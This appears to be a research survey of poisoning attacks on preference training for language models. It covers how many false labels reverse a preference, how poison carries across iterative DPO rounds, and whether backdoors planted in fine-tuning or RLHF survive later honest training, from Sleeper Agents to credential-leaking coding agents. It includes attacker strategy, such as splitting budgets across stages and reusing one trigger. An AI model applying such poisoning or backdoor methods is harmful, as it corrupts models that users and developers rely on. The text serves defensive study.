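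The saving is greatest when comparisons far outnumber features. With artificial data, it appeared once there were about five comparisons per feature. The researchers then applied the method to Wang and colleagues' attack, which flips 5% of the labels to make answers longer, and trained three language models with DPO.

| Dataset | Model | Reduction in flips | Increase in answer length, original attack | Increase with fewer flips |
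|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic, 160,800 comparisons | Phi-3.5-mini | 30% | 55% | 27% |
| Anthropic | Llama 2 7B | 30% | 108% | 87% |
| Anthropic | Llama 2 13B | 20% | 163% | 127% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, 73,907 comparisons | Phi-3.5-mini | 13% | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama 2 7B | 11% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama 2 13B | 8% | 25% | 37% |

On the Anthropic data, the attack with fewer flips was also weaker. For Phi-3.5-mini, removing 30% of the flips halved the effect. The effect should have stayed the same in theory, but the theory assumes fixed features, and DPO trained the whole model. Rounding the calculated probabilities to actual labels also introduces errors. The attacker therefore needs somewhat fewer flips, but the reduction is modest.

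*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* gives a minimum number of label flips for DPO, assuming a log-linear policy, in which fixed features and adjustable weights determine the probability of each response. For such a policy, flipping a label changes the gradient, the direction in which training pushes the weights, by the same amount throughout training. This is because the correct and false labels push in opposite directions with strengths that always add up to 1 (for example, 0.12 and 0.88 at a score gap of 2).

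The attacker therefore needs a set of flips that cancels the honest data's push away from the target policy. If that push has length $\|g^\dagger\|$, the minimum is

$$\frac{\|g^\dagger\|}{2\beta}$$

flips, because no single flip can shift the gradient by more than $2\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a push of length 50, the attacker needs at least 250. Doubling the number of honest comparisons of the same kind doubles the push, and so doubles the minimum. Adding honest comparisons that have nothing to do with the target leaves it roughly unchanged. This may help explain why Hillel and colleagues' 100 poisoned examples still worked among 10,000 unrelated clean ones.

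Even a large number of flips may fail, because they have to push the gradient in the right direction. A hundred flips that all push the same way shift the gradient ten times as far as a hundred equally strong flips at right angles to one another. The paper uses this difference to derive conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can reach the target. When those conditions don't hold, an attack may or may not exist.

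In each test on real comparisons, the researchers first chose which labels to flip and then defined the target as the result of those flips, so a successful attack always existed. In one test with 50 comparisons, both of their algorithms recovered all seven flips, which shows that the algorithms can find a hidden solution. But an attacker who starts from a desired behaviour may find that no set of flips produces it, and the tests don't show how often that happens.

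An attacker who can add comparisons doesn't have this problem. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* assumes the attacker can create a pair of responses with any desired difference in features. With no honest data, the attacker needs very few pairs. For example, 15 identical comparisons suffice if the desired reward has a weight vector of length 2 and the penalty on large weights is 1. If there are already 44,000 honest comparisons, the corresponding formula for single prompts and responses guarantees success only if the attacker adds about 632,000 more.

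The second figure is an upper bound, and the true requirement could be far lower. With about as much honest data, Baumgärtner and colleagues needed only 2,000 added comparisons to promote Coca-Cola, although they wanted one kind of mention rather than a completely specified policy. The formulas that grow with the dataset are upper bounds, so they don't show that an attacker must add comparisons in proportion to the dataset's size, although *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* describes the earlier paper as showing this.

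The lower bound for DPO also guarantees little, because it subtracts the number of honest comparisons. If the target and reference policies are 10 units apart in their weights and the penalty is again 1, the attacker needs at least 360 comparisons minus the number in the honest dataset. Once that dataset has 360 comparisons, the bound no longer rules out any attack. The paper suggests that DPO stays closer to the reference policy than RLHF does when the target is far away, but that comparison relies on the same lower bound.

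These results also show why data coverage matters, meaning how thoroughly the honest comparisons test the differences between responses that the attacker cares about. When coverage is thin, few honest labels counteract the attack, which helps an attacker who can add comparisons. An attacker who can only flip labels also benefits from this, but has fewer useful labels to flip. One of the upper bounds in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning* increases as coverage gets thinner, which makes its guarantee weaker but doesn't show that the attack is harder.

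### What carries over to language models

The most useful lesson from theory is to compare the number of false labels with the number of honest labels about the same behaviour. An attacker can maintain a bias by continuing to add false labels as honest ones accumulate, but a one-time attack can't maintain it if later rounds keep collecting honest labels about that behaviour.

The exact bounds apply less well in practice. Most of these proofs assume that the reward model can represent the true reward exactly (that the rewards are realisable) and that all honest annotators share that reward. Real annotators disagree more than chance would explain, and a reward model can't match them all. Some sincere labels would then act like corruption, and a developer couldn't tell how large $C$ was. The interception attack also needs a reward model that can give zero reward to everything outside a narrow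 set of responses, but a neural network would probably give some reward to similar text.

Fixed features are another simplification that makes each flip's effect predictable. A neural network changes its features during training and can learn to detect a trigger it previously ignored. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack* also considers a reward model with adjustable features. In the worst case for the developer, the minimum number of flips can then be much smaller, because the attacker has to satisfy only one equation instead of $n$. This result is pessimistic because training might not produce the attacker's reward model, but a minimum that assumes fixed features still can't guarantee a language model's safety.

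Real annotators also get less feedback than the theoretical adversary. The online learners update after every comparison or small group of comparisons, whereas a developer may collect many thousands of labels before changing the policy. In six rounds of collection, an annotator would have only five chances to adjust to the effect of earlier labels.

The most important difference between the online learners and a language model may be that the learners explore deliberately. They can pick any response, and they choose uncertain ones to find out whether those are better than they look. A language model usually samples from its current policy, which is why mixed pairs can be scarce. If false labels make a good response rare, honest annotators may seldom see it again, so they can't correct the mistake.

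## How a false preference passes from one round to the next

A false label from the first round can affect a model several rounds later only through the old comparisons that the developer keeps, the weights from which the next round starts, the reference policy, or the policy's own responses, which annotators label next. Developers make separate choices about each of these, so the same attack can disappear in one pipeline and grow in another.

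### The four carriers and what removes them

A false preference passes most directly from one round to the next through old comparisons. If the developer trains each new reward model on everything collected so far, that model learns the old false labels again, even when the policy starts afresh. Deleting the false comparisons would solve this, but the developer seldom knows which ones they are. The practical alternative is to drop whole rounds, but developers have a good reason to keep old data. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds without poisoning the data, using a policy of 410 million parameters and a much larger reward model in place of human annotators. Training on all the comparisons gave better policies than training on only the latest ones.

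Old labels can also affect later rounds through averaged reward models and reused responses. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the reward models from all rounds, and an average of five would keep about a fifth of what a poisoned one had learned. Llama 3's reward model selected responses for supervised training. If a reward model used this way were poisoned, reusing those responses in later rounds would pass on its preferences.

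When a round continues training the previous round's policy, a habit in that policy's weights carries over. Restarting from an early checkpoint, as Anthropic did, removes any habit learned since. In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, restarted policies improved from round to round, while policies that continued from the previous one over-optimised in the second round and never recovered. Starting from a blend of the old starting point and the new policy worked better than continuing, but the worst runs still didn't recover. Over-optimisation caused these failures, so they only suggest that a planted preference could be as hard to remove.

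The third carrier is the reference policy. Training penalises the policy for moving away from the reference, so a fixed reference pulls it back towards its original behaviour. If the developer replaces the reference with the latest policy each round, the penalty instead keeps the policy close to what it learned in the last round, including any false preferences. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) describes a fixed reference as confining the search to the neighbourhood of the starting model, while an updated one lets small steps add up. Keeping the original reference removes this carrier, provided that nobody had poisoned the original. But updating the reference can improve performance, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that it did so in the 2024 paper's comparison.

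The fourth carrier is the policy's own output. A policy that has picked up the target behaviour changes how many mixed pairs annotators see next, and may leave them few chances to vote for the honest alternative. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the penalty is weak, online DPO may take exponentially many rounds to find a good response that the reference policy rarely writes. The paper also constructs a worst case for a related algorithm. With a penalty strength of $\beta = 0.02$, its bound implies that the learner has at least an even chance of still being well short of the best policy after about 33,500 samples, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the bound is almost uninformative.

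Taking some responses from another model weakens this mechanism. Nan and colleagues describe XPO, which draws one response from the current policy and the other from the reference policy. If the current policy shows the target behaviour 90% of the time and the reference policy 1% of the time, 89% of pairs contain one response with the behaviour and one without, compared with 18% when the current policy generates both.

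In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) restarted each of five rounds from the initial model, so a false preference could pass between rounds only through the old comparisons and the newly sampled responses. They had trained the initial model to use a certain keyword in its better responses and omit it from its worse ones. A model judge preferred the better responses, so the reward model learned to favour the keyword without any false labels. The resulting policy soon used the keyword nearly every time, so most new pairs had it in both responses. By the fifth round, training on the pooled data produced a much weaker preference for the keyword, but response quality also improved more slowly.

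Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a pair with the keyword in both responses should not change the keyword's score. Such pairs may have helped by teaching the reward model to recognise quality directly, so the keyword was no longer a useful clue. They also took up a growing share of the reward model's training.

### When attackers can reverse a preference

A small calculation, meant as an illustration and not a forecast, shows how these carriers interact. It uses the earlier threshold for reversing a preference, but $q$ now stands for the share of mixed pairs on which honest annotators prefer the target behaviour. If attackers supply a share $a$ of the labels on those pairs, the observed share in favour of the target is

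$$s = a + (1-a)\,q.$$

Attackers who supply few of the labels can reverse a preference only when honest annotators are almost evenly split. If attackers supply a fraction $a$ of the labels and always choose their target, and honest annotators choose it with probability $q$, the target's expected share of the labels exceeds one half only if $a > (0.5 - q)/(1 - q)$. The attackers need about 29% of the labels when $q = 0.30$, and about 2% when $q = 0.49$. A worker who supplied 4% of the labels, the average among Anthropic's 20 busiest workers, could reverse a preference only if honest annotators already chose the target at least about 48% of the time.

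Under the Bradley-Terry model, a share $s$ corresponds to a reward gap of

$$D = \log\frac{s}{1-s},$$

which is positive when the labels favour the target. At $q = 0.30$, a 5% attack changes the gap from −0.85 to −0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, one round of training to the exact solution then leaves the odds of the target behaviour five times as high as clean training would, but still only about a thousandth of what they were. The attack has slowed the decline without stopping it.

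### What repetition adds

Whenever training reaches the exact solution, the odds of the target behaviour equal the reference policy's odds multiplied by $e^{D/\beta}$. If the reference never changes, further rounds with the same gap leave the policy where it was after the first. If each round's policy becomes the next reference, the odds are multiplied by this factor again each round. The table starts the target behaviour at 1% and sets $D/\beta = 1$. The last column starts from the end of the run with the updated reference and reverses the gap.

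| Rounds completed | Fixed reference | Updated reference | Updated reference, gap reversed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 36% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% | 17% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 17% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 2.7% | 36% | 1.0% |

Four rounds with an updated reference have the same effect as one round with a quarter of the penalty, because $\pi_4 \propto \pi_0\, e^{4D/\beta}$. The growth doesn't require new false labels, since a developer who trained four times on the same comparisons, updating the reference each time, would get the same 36%. The behaviour also fades by the same rule when honest labels outweigh false ones.

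At $\beta = 0.1$, a ratio of 1 means that the labels favour the target on only 52.5% of mixed pairs. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that DPO worked best with $\beta$ at 0.01 or 0.02 when the reference was the model after supervised training. At 0.02, a ratio of 1 requires a majority of only 50.5%. Real training stops well before the exact solution, so actual steps are probably much smaller than these figures imply.

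### One-time and standing attackers

If a one-time attacker falsifies 5% of the labels in the first round and the developer pools five equal rounds, 1% of all the labels are false. If a standing attacker falsifies 5% in every round, the share stays at 5%, above the 2% threshold for a near-tie with $q = 0.49$. The one-time attacker's share drops below that threshold in the third round.

This dilution requires new honest labels on the same behaviour. For example, if later rounds add no mixed pairs about phones, 5% of the labels on phone recommendations are still false.

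Whether the policy recovers also depends on the reference. The next table shows how often the policy shows the behaviour after five rounds if it starts at 30%, with $q = 0.49$, $\beta = 0.1$ and an attacker who controls 5% of the labels on mixed pairs. It assumes that every round has the same number of mixed pairs and that training reaches the exact solution.

| Comparisons used | Reference | No attacker | One-time attacker | Standing attacker |
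|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Latest round only | Fixed | 22% | 22% | 44% |
| All rounds | Fixed | 22% | 26% | 44% |
| Latest round only | Updated | 5% | 14% | 90% |
| All rounds | Updated | 5% | 37% | 90% |

With a fixed reference and only the latest comparisons, the one-time attack has no lasting effect. With pooled data and an updated reference, the behaviour is still more common after five rounds than at the start, although 99% of the pooled labels are honest. This is because training used the first round's false labels five times, and updating the reference preserved the increases from the first two rounds. The behaviour would decline in later rounds, because the pooled labels now slightly favour the honest response.

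Updating the reference also helps honest annotators. Without an attacker, it takes the behaviour from 30% down to 5%, instead of 22%.

Researchers have studied an attacker who acts in every round in a related setting, where a company retrains a generator on outputs its users select. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that, if all the users are honest, repeated retraining maximises their expected reward. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, add a share of malicious users to every round. The expected reward still rises if the malicious users' tastes correlate positively with everyone else's, but if the correlation is negative, that guarantee no longer holds and the reward may fall or oscillate.

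Wei and Zhang tested this on small image generators by flipping 20% of the preference labels in each round. When they chose the flips to do the most damage, the average reward kept falling. With random flips, it rose slightly and then fluctuated. Mixing in real images pulled the generator towards the distribution of real images, but not towards what honest users preferred. A fixed reference policy has a similar limitation, because it holds the policy near its starting point even when honest users want something better.

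Attackers can succeed as a minority in this kind of loop, because each selected output becomes a training example. Suppose 5% of users are malicious and always select an output with the target behaviour from a large set, while honest users would choose the alternative 73% of the time in a direct comparison. By Wei and Zhang's formula, the behaviour settles at about 8% of outputs. If the malicious users leave, it falls to about 3% after one more round and 1% after two. A pipeline that does supervised training on well-rated responses has a similar weakness.

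### Why honest labels may not correct a backdoor

Adding honest labels in later rounds does little against a backdoor, because honest annotators rarely use the trigger. The added labels may reduce false labels from 5% to 1% of the total, but nearly all the labels on triggered prompts are still false.

Discarding the old comparisons removes the false labels from future training, but a policy that continues from its old weights may keep the backdoor. Training on honest labels can then correct it only if what the policy learns on ordinary prompts carries over to triggered ones. Suppose a backdoor works 90% of the time, and each round of honest labels lowers the log-odds of the bad behaviour by 1 on ordinary prompts. If the full effect carries over, the attack success rate falls below 10% in the fifth round. If a tenth of it carries over, that takes 44 rounds.

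The attacker's choice of trigger affects how often honest annotators see it. If the trigger appears in one honest prompt in 10,000, a round of 20,000 comparisons includes about two prompts that contain it. Hahm and colleagues chose an everyday phrase that was already common in their prompts. Annotators would often see such a trigger and could vote against the behaviour it sets off if they disliked it. But Hahm and colleagues had tied the behaviour to better responses, so their judges usually preferred responses that showed it.

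### The calculation's limits, and the TPMM-DPO account

The calculation treats a behaviour as either present or absent, with the same reward gap on every prompt. It also keeps $q$ constant, but honest annotators may lose patience with a behaviour as it becomes more common. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) raises this possibility while describing how repeated preference training could strengthen a trait in each cycle. The number of mixed pairs would change too, so a standing attacker would get fewer useful labels once the behaviour was very common.

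Chance is another omission. If honest annotators prefer the target on 49% of mixed pairs, the target will still win a majority in about 39% of rounds with only 50 mixed pairs, even without an attacker. The next round replaces that error if the reference is fixed and the data is fresh, but if the reference is updated, the error stays in the policy and later errors add to it.

*TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) gives a similar explanation for why iterative DPO can deteriorate. A policy that has learned from false labels becomes the next reference, so its bias enters the next round's objective. Noise then accumulates as the reference drifts. Fu and Xue trained Llama 3.2 3B for three rounds. After each round, the policy wrote new responses, a larger reward model labelled them, and Fu and Xue randomly flipped a share of the labels. Their remedy is to use a weighted average of the policies from all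 rounds so far as the next reference.

The table shows how often a model judge preferred each policy to the starting model, in percent.

| Labels flipped in every round | Iterative DPO, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | TPMM-DPO, round 3 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 50.1 |
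| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 46.4 |

The odds rule explains part of this. Random flips shrink every gap, but they reverse the average preference only when more than half of the labels are false. The policy should therefore improve in every round when 0%, 10% or 30% of labels are false, stay level at 50% and get worse at 70%. The results fit at 0%, 50% and 70%, but at 10% and 30% the policy improved in the second round and fell back in the third.

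Those two drops are only about 2 points, and with 1,000 test prompts, chance alone gives each win rate a standard error of about 1.5 points. But at 10%, the win rate on prompts from a different dataset also fell in the third round, from 57.4% to 51.1%, so the decline is probably real. It could come from chance errors that add up from round to round, as Fu and Xue propose, or from over-optimisation of a consistent bias. *AIPO* (2024), which also updates the reference each round, reports that longer iterative training worsens a model's tendency to write long answers.

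Fu and Xue didn't include a multi-round run with a fixed reference, so their experiment can't show that the moving reference caused the decline. The results for their remedy, averaging, also leave the cause uncertain. If averaging worked mainly by removing accumulated noise, it should help most when there is the most noise. But in the third round it added 6.9 points with no labels flipped, 8.7 with 10% flipped and 5.7 with 30% flipped.

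Averaging should also slow the growth of a false preference. If averaging the weights roughly averages the log-odds, and every past policy counts equally, the behaviour that grew from 1% to 36% over four rounds would reach only about 7.5%. But averaging would slow the growth of good behaviour too, and TPMM-DPO improved faster than iterative DPO even on clean labels, so its advantage there presumably comes from something else, such as less over-optimisation.

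There is also evidence that moving the reference can make training more stable. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) updated the reference during training on existing preference data, either by blending in the current policy at every step or by replacing the reference at intervals. They report gains of 9.5 points for DPO on general chat benchmarks with Llama 3, and better responses than ordinary DPO at the same KL divergence from the starting model. They added no false labels. Their result is compatible with Fu and Xue's if a moving reference mainly accumulates the effects of the labels, because it would then help when the labels are accurate and do harm when they are not.

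An attacker's labels would do more damage than the same number of random flips because they all push in one direction. For a near-tie with $q = 0.49$, flipping 10% of the labels at random changes the gap from −0.040 to −0.032, so the honest response still leads. An attacker who supplies 10% of the labels changes it to +0.16. Fu and Xue also added new flips in every round, so their noise is comparable to that of an attacker who stays active throughout, and their experiment doesn't measure how quickly a policy would recover once the false labels stopped.

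## Evidence that later training suppresses earlier poison

The calculations for successive rounds suggest that honest labels can gradually undo a one-time attack on an everyday behaviour but may leave a backdoor in place. Experiments on backdoors give mixed results. In one study, a single honest stage of preference training almost completely suppressed a backdoor, even though the honest data didn't include the trigger. In others, backdoors survived every honest stage that followed.

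### An honest stage after a poisoned one

Sanderson and colleagues trained four models, Llama 3 8B and the 1.7B, 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3, in several stages, any of which an attacker might have poisoned. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on 20,000 general instructions and 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. To plant a backdoor, they added an ordinary-sounding phrase to some of the harmful requests and replaced the refusals of those requests with harmful answers. Poisoning 2% of the refusals made the models comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the phrase, though they still refused nearly all harmful requests without it.

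The researchers next did preference training on Anthropic's public harmlessness comparisons, using either DPO or a reward model and PPO, with the backdoored model as the reference policy. They then inspected the final model's answers to 250 new harmful requests, with and without the trigger.

When the comparisons were honest, the attack success rate fell to nearly zero at every model size, with either algorithm. On Qwen3 1.7B, honest DPO reduced it to 0% even after Sanderson and colleagues had poisoned 4% of the refusals.

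These were successive stages on fixed data, not rounds of fresh collection, since nobody labelled anything that the backdoored models wrote.

### Suppression and removal

Honest data can suppress a backdoor even if it never contains the trigger, because training a model to refuse harmful requests in general will probably make it refuse those with the trigger more often too. DPO keeps pushing the model toward refusal even if it already refuses every ordinary harmful request, because the DPO loss measures change relative to the reference policy.

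Later training can suppress a backdoor's effect without removing the backdoor, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a backdoored model complies with 1% of ordinary harmful requests and 90% of triggered ones, which means the trigger adds 6.8 to the log-odds of complying. If honest training lowers the log-odds by 6 on all harmful requests, compliance with triggered requests drops to about 2%, and a test of a few dozen prompts might well miss it. But the trigger still adds 6.8. If a second, smaller attack raises the log-odds on triggered requests by 4, the model complies with 55% of them. After the same attack, an equally cautious model without the earlier backdoor would comply with only 0.14%.

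Training has suppressed a behaviour rather than removed it if the model no longer shows the behaviour but retains something that makes it easier to corrupt again than a model that was never poisoned. The attack success rate can be low in either case, so telling them apart requires another test, such as training the cleaned model and a never-poisoned model on the same small amount of poisoned data.

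### Poison in both stages

Sanderson and colleagues also poisoned the comparisons, by adding the same trigger to randomly chosen prompts and swapping the labels. The table gives their results for DPO on Qwen3 1.7B, with approximate counts calculated from the sizes of the two datasets.

| Refusals poisoned | Comparisons poisoned | Poisoned items in total | Attack success rate after DPO |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
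| 4% | 0% | 180 | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 638 | 92.8% |
| 0% | 2% | 851 | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 448 | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 303 | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that an attacker with a fixed budget of 1.5% does better to split it between the stages. But they add a percentage of 4,500 refusals to a percentage of about 42,500 comparisons, so the two 1.5% budgets contain different numbers of poisoned items. Counting items makes their case stronger, since 448 poisoned items split between the stages did better than 638 in the comparisons alone. They also describe the last row, 2% of refusals plus 0.5% of comparisons, as a larger budget that achieved less, but it has fewer poisoned items than the row above and only half as many poisoned comparisons.

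With PPO, the attack needed both poisoned comparisons and poisoned fine-tuning data. Corrupting 5% of the comparisons had almost no effect on its own, but combined with poisoned fine-tuning it produced a strong backdoor on the larger models. Rando and Tramèr's backdoor appeared at about 5%, but their main runs also included poisoned fine-tuning examples. Qwen3 1.7B resisted the combination even with 10% of the comparisons poisoned. Sanderson and colleagues attribute this to its size, though only one of their models was that small.

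The formula for the best policy helps explain why the two kinds of poison work together. With the penalty strength used here for PPO, $\beta = 0.3$, a 1-point bonus for harmful answers multiplies their odds by 28. If the policy complies with triggered requests 0.1% of the time, the bonus raises that rate to only 2.7%. If fine-tuning has raised the rate to 90%, the bonus brings it to 99.6%. An unpoisoned reward model that deducts 2 points from harmful answers would instead reduce the rate from 90% to about 1%.

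The success of the combined attacks does not confirm that honest preference training had deactivated the fine-tuning backdoor without eliminating it, although Sanderson and colleagues take it as confirmation. The combined runs had no honest stage between the two doses of poison. The poisoned comparisons were present from the start of preference training, so they may have prevented the backdoor from fading rather than revived it.

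Their three-stage experiment is a better test because it puts an honest stage between the two poisoned ones. They poisoned the fine-tuning data of Llama 3 8B, ran honest DPO, and then ran PPO with 5% of the reward model's comparisons poisoned. The backdoor didn't come back, and Qwen3 8B gave similar results. After honest DPO, the model behaved much like one fine-tuned on unpoisoned data. This is some evidence of removal, but PPO can only reinforce answers that the policy writes. A backdoor that worked 2% of the time might have been too rare for PPO to reinforce, even though a few directly harmful examples could have restored it.

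A backdoor planted with poisoned comparisons during DPO persisted through PPO. But the reward model in that run was also poisoned, so the result doesn't show whether such a backdoor would survive a later stage without poisoning.

The strength of the combined attacks also depends on both doses using the same trigger. In another experiment on Llama, the researchers poisoned 1% of the fine-tuning refusals with one trigger and 1% of the DPO comparisons with another, then scored the trained model's answers with a clean reward model. The average score was 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the fine-tuning trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger, so the DPO poison did little to preserve the fine-tuning backdoor. Attackers who don't coordinate may therefore help each other much less than the results with a shared trigger suggest, and an annotator who wants to preserve a backdoor should probably keep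 using the same trigger.

### Sleeper Agents and its follow-ups

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) reported much more persistent backdoors. They trained versions of Anthropic's Claude to repeat a hostile sentence or insert security flaws into code when the prompt contained a trigger. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning with a preference model, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and penalises it.

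Later work suggests that this persistence depends heavily on training details. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication posted on the Alignment Forum, planted the hostile-sentence backdoor in Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, where it initially worked every time. The researchers then tried to train it out with supervised fine-tuning on either ordinary assistant answers or answers in the style of a pirate. When planting the backdoor, they also varied the optimiser (the algorithm that turns errors into weight changes) and whether the normal answers in the training data came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, which they then deleted.

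| Model | Scratchpad reasoning behind the normal answers | Optimiser | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Survived | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Survived | Survived |

The pirate training had only suppressed the backdoor, which returned when the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again. They suspect that the pirate style had spread to prompts containing the trigger and displaced the hostile sentence. The backdoor also returned when the pirate training had updated all of the model's weights, so training only a small set of added weights doesn't fully explain its return.

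In some runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the honest training and then returned as it continued. The researchers couldn't predict or explain this. A developer who tests a model once, finds no backdoor and keeps training it could therefore end up with a version that has one.

The learning rate also affected how quickly training removed the backdoor. On the 70B models, pirate training removed it in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate but took more than ten times as many at a third of that rate. The higher rate also noticeably reduced the models' general abilities, although the researchers expect that further training could restore most of them.

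*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) shows another way suppression can be partial. It studies a defence in which the developer plants a second backdoor, with a known trigger and a harmless response, then trains it away in the hope of removing the hidden one too. Planting the second backdoor sometimes erased the hidden one, weakened it or redirected it to a new action, and sometimes left it intact. Training the second one away then stopped nearly all of the remaining malicious actions, but the model could still recognise the hidden backdoor's trigger. Such a model may need less new poison to misbehave again, though that would need testing.

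### What reinforcement learning leaves in place

Two studies from 2026 followed backdoors through reinforcement learning on practical tasks. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made three coding models leak credentials when a trigger appeared in the code. They then gave each model 3,000 updates of clean supervised fine-tuning, followed by 150 steps of GRPO that rewarded it for fixing software bugs.

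| Model | Attack success rate after planting | After honest fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the suppression. Reinforcement learning barely changed what poisoned behaviour remained, and when the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in a task, the 30B model's rate of that behaviour rose from 6% to 12%. With only 100 test prompts, that increase could be chance. The 30B results are also hard to generalise from because the model solved 34% of benchmark tasks before anyone tampered with it and only 5% at the end, a drop that a developer would surely have noticed.

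Zhan and colleagues also found that backdoors survived fine-tuning better when they were stronger or when their training conflicted less with the honest training. When they refined the 7B model's backdoor with both factors in mind before the honest training began, its success rate was 74% after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning.

*Kerkoporta* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a 9B coding model. Planting a backdoor made the model worse at ordinary tasks, and GRPO repaired the damage. Excluding attempts that timed out, the backdoored model solved 57.8% of tasks on a command-line benchmark after 22 steps, compared with 51.3% for a model without the backdoor. The attack success rate hardly changed, so improvement on ordinary tasks doesn't show that a backdoor has weakened.

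### Why the results disagree

The amount of training used to plant the backdoor is probably part of the explanation. Sanderson and colleagues used between 22 and 180 poisoned fine-tuning examples in the runs where honest preference training removed the backdoor. The Sleeper Agents replication used roughly 235,000 triggered examples for each 70B model, and its researchers confirmed that more of this training generally made a backdoor harder to remove. Quantity is not the only factor, though, because the backdoor that was hardest to remove, on Llama 8B, came from only about 50,000 triggered examples.

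The effect of later training also depends on which behaviour it discourages. Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons directly discourage compliance with harmful requests, which is the behaviour Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor produced. Ordinary assistant training rarely discourages a hostile sentence that the model writes only after a trigger. This difference may explain why PPO suppressed a backdoor in one study while GRPO preserved backdoors in two others. The PPO reward model penalised harmful answers, whereas GRPO rewarded finished tasks. However, the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* also survived reinforcement learning that rewarded harmlessness, so this can't be the full explanation.

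An attacker can also poison a model before any of these stages, during pretraining. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2025) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data for models of up to 7 billion parameters. Three of its four attacks measurably survived both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. So DPO on clean data does not always remove earlier poison, although Sanderson and colleagues' results alone might suggest that it does.

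Model size predicts backdoor persistence less well than it first appeared to. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors persisted better in larger models, but according to the replication, they compared sizes only for reinforcement learning. The replication gives weak evidence that smaller models retain backdoors better during supervised fine-tuning, though it also mentions other small models that easily lost the backdoor under ordinary fine-tuning. Zhan and colleagues' three models show no trend with size, and Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor nearly vanished at every size.

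A malicious annotator's few hundred false labels are closer in number to Sanderson and colleagues' poisoned examples than to 235,000. Later honest training therefore seems more likely than not to suppress their effect, if the attack stops and the later data covers the same kind of request. This inference comes from backdoors that researchers planted with written answers, and preference labels may have weaker or stronger effects.

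### Whether new labels correct a reward model's errors

The four-round experiment by Wolf and colleagues collected new labels on samples from the current policy, but it had no attacker. In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, a 7B model labelled them in place of human annotators, and a much smaller reward model learned from the labels. The policy then trained against the reward model for 6,000 steps with a very weak penalty ($\beta = 0.0001$), which left it largely free to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

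In the first round, the policy's true score, as measured by the 7B model, fell below zero once the KL divergence from the starting policy passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that started afresh each round still had positive true scores at that divergence. The small reward model's scores moved closer to the 7B model's with each round, mostly in the first three, but a small gap remained.

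New labels can correct these errors because the policy's responses reveal them. When the policy learns to exploit a flaw in the reward model, the judge marks down the resulting responses in the next round, and the new reward model learns from those labels. Honest annotators would also see an untriggered bias, such as constant praise for one phone manufacturer, but they would usually miss a backdoor because they seldom use the trigger.

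Poison is also harder to correct than the errors in this experiment, which came from too little data rather than false labels. Wolf and colleagues' judge followed one consistent preference throughout. In a poisoned pipeline, the new labels would have to outweigh old ones that reinforce the mistake.

Pooling worked best in these experiments, apparently because it gave the reward model more data. When Wolf and colleagues sampled from all the rounds but kept the sample no larger than one round, the result was only slightly better than using the latest round alone. A developer who suspects that the first round is poisoned could therefore perhaps discard it with little loss in performance, provided that there are enough new comparisons to replace it.

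Other experiments suggest that pooling would do little to dilute a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on poisoned examples shuffled together with ordinary ones. Raising the number of ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack success rate, which depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model saw. Ordinary data had more effect when it came after the poison. In a separate test on a 6.9B model during pretraining, a backdoor that had worked almost every time slowly weakened once the poisoned text stopped.

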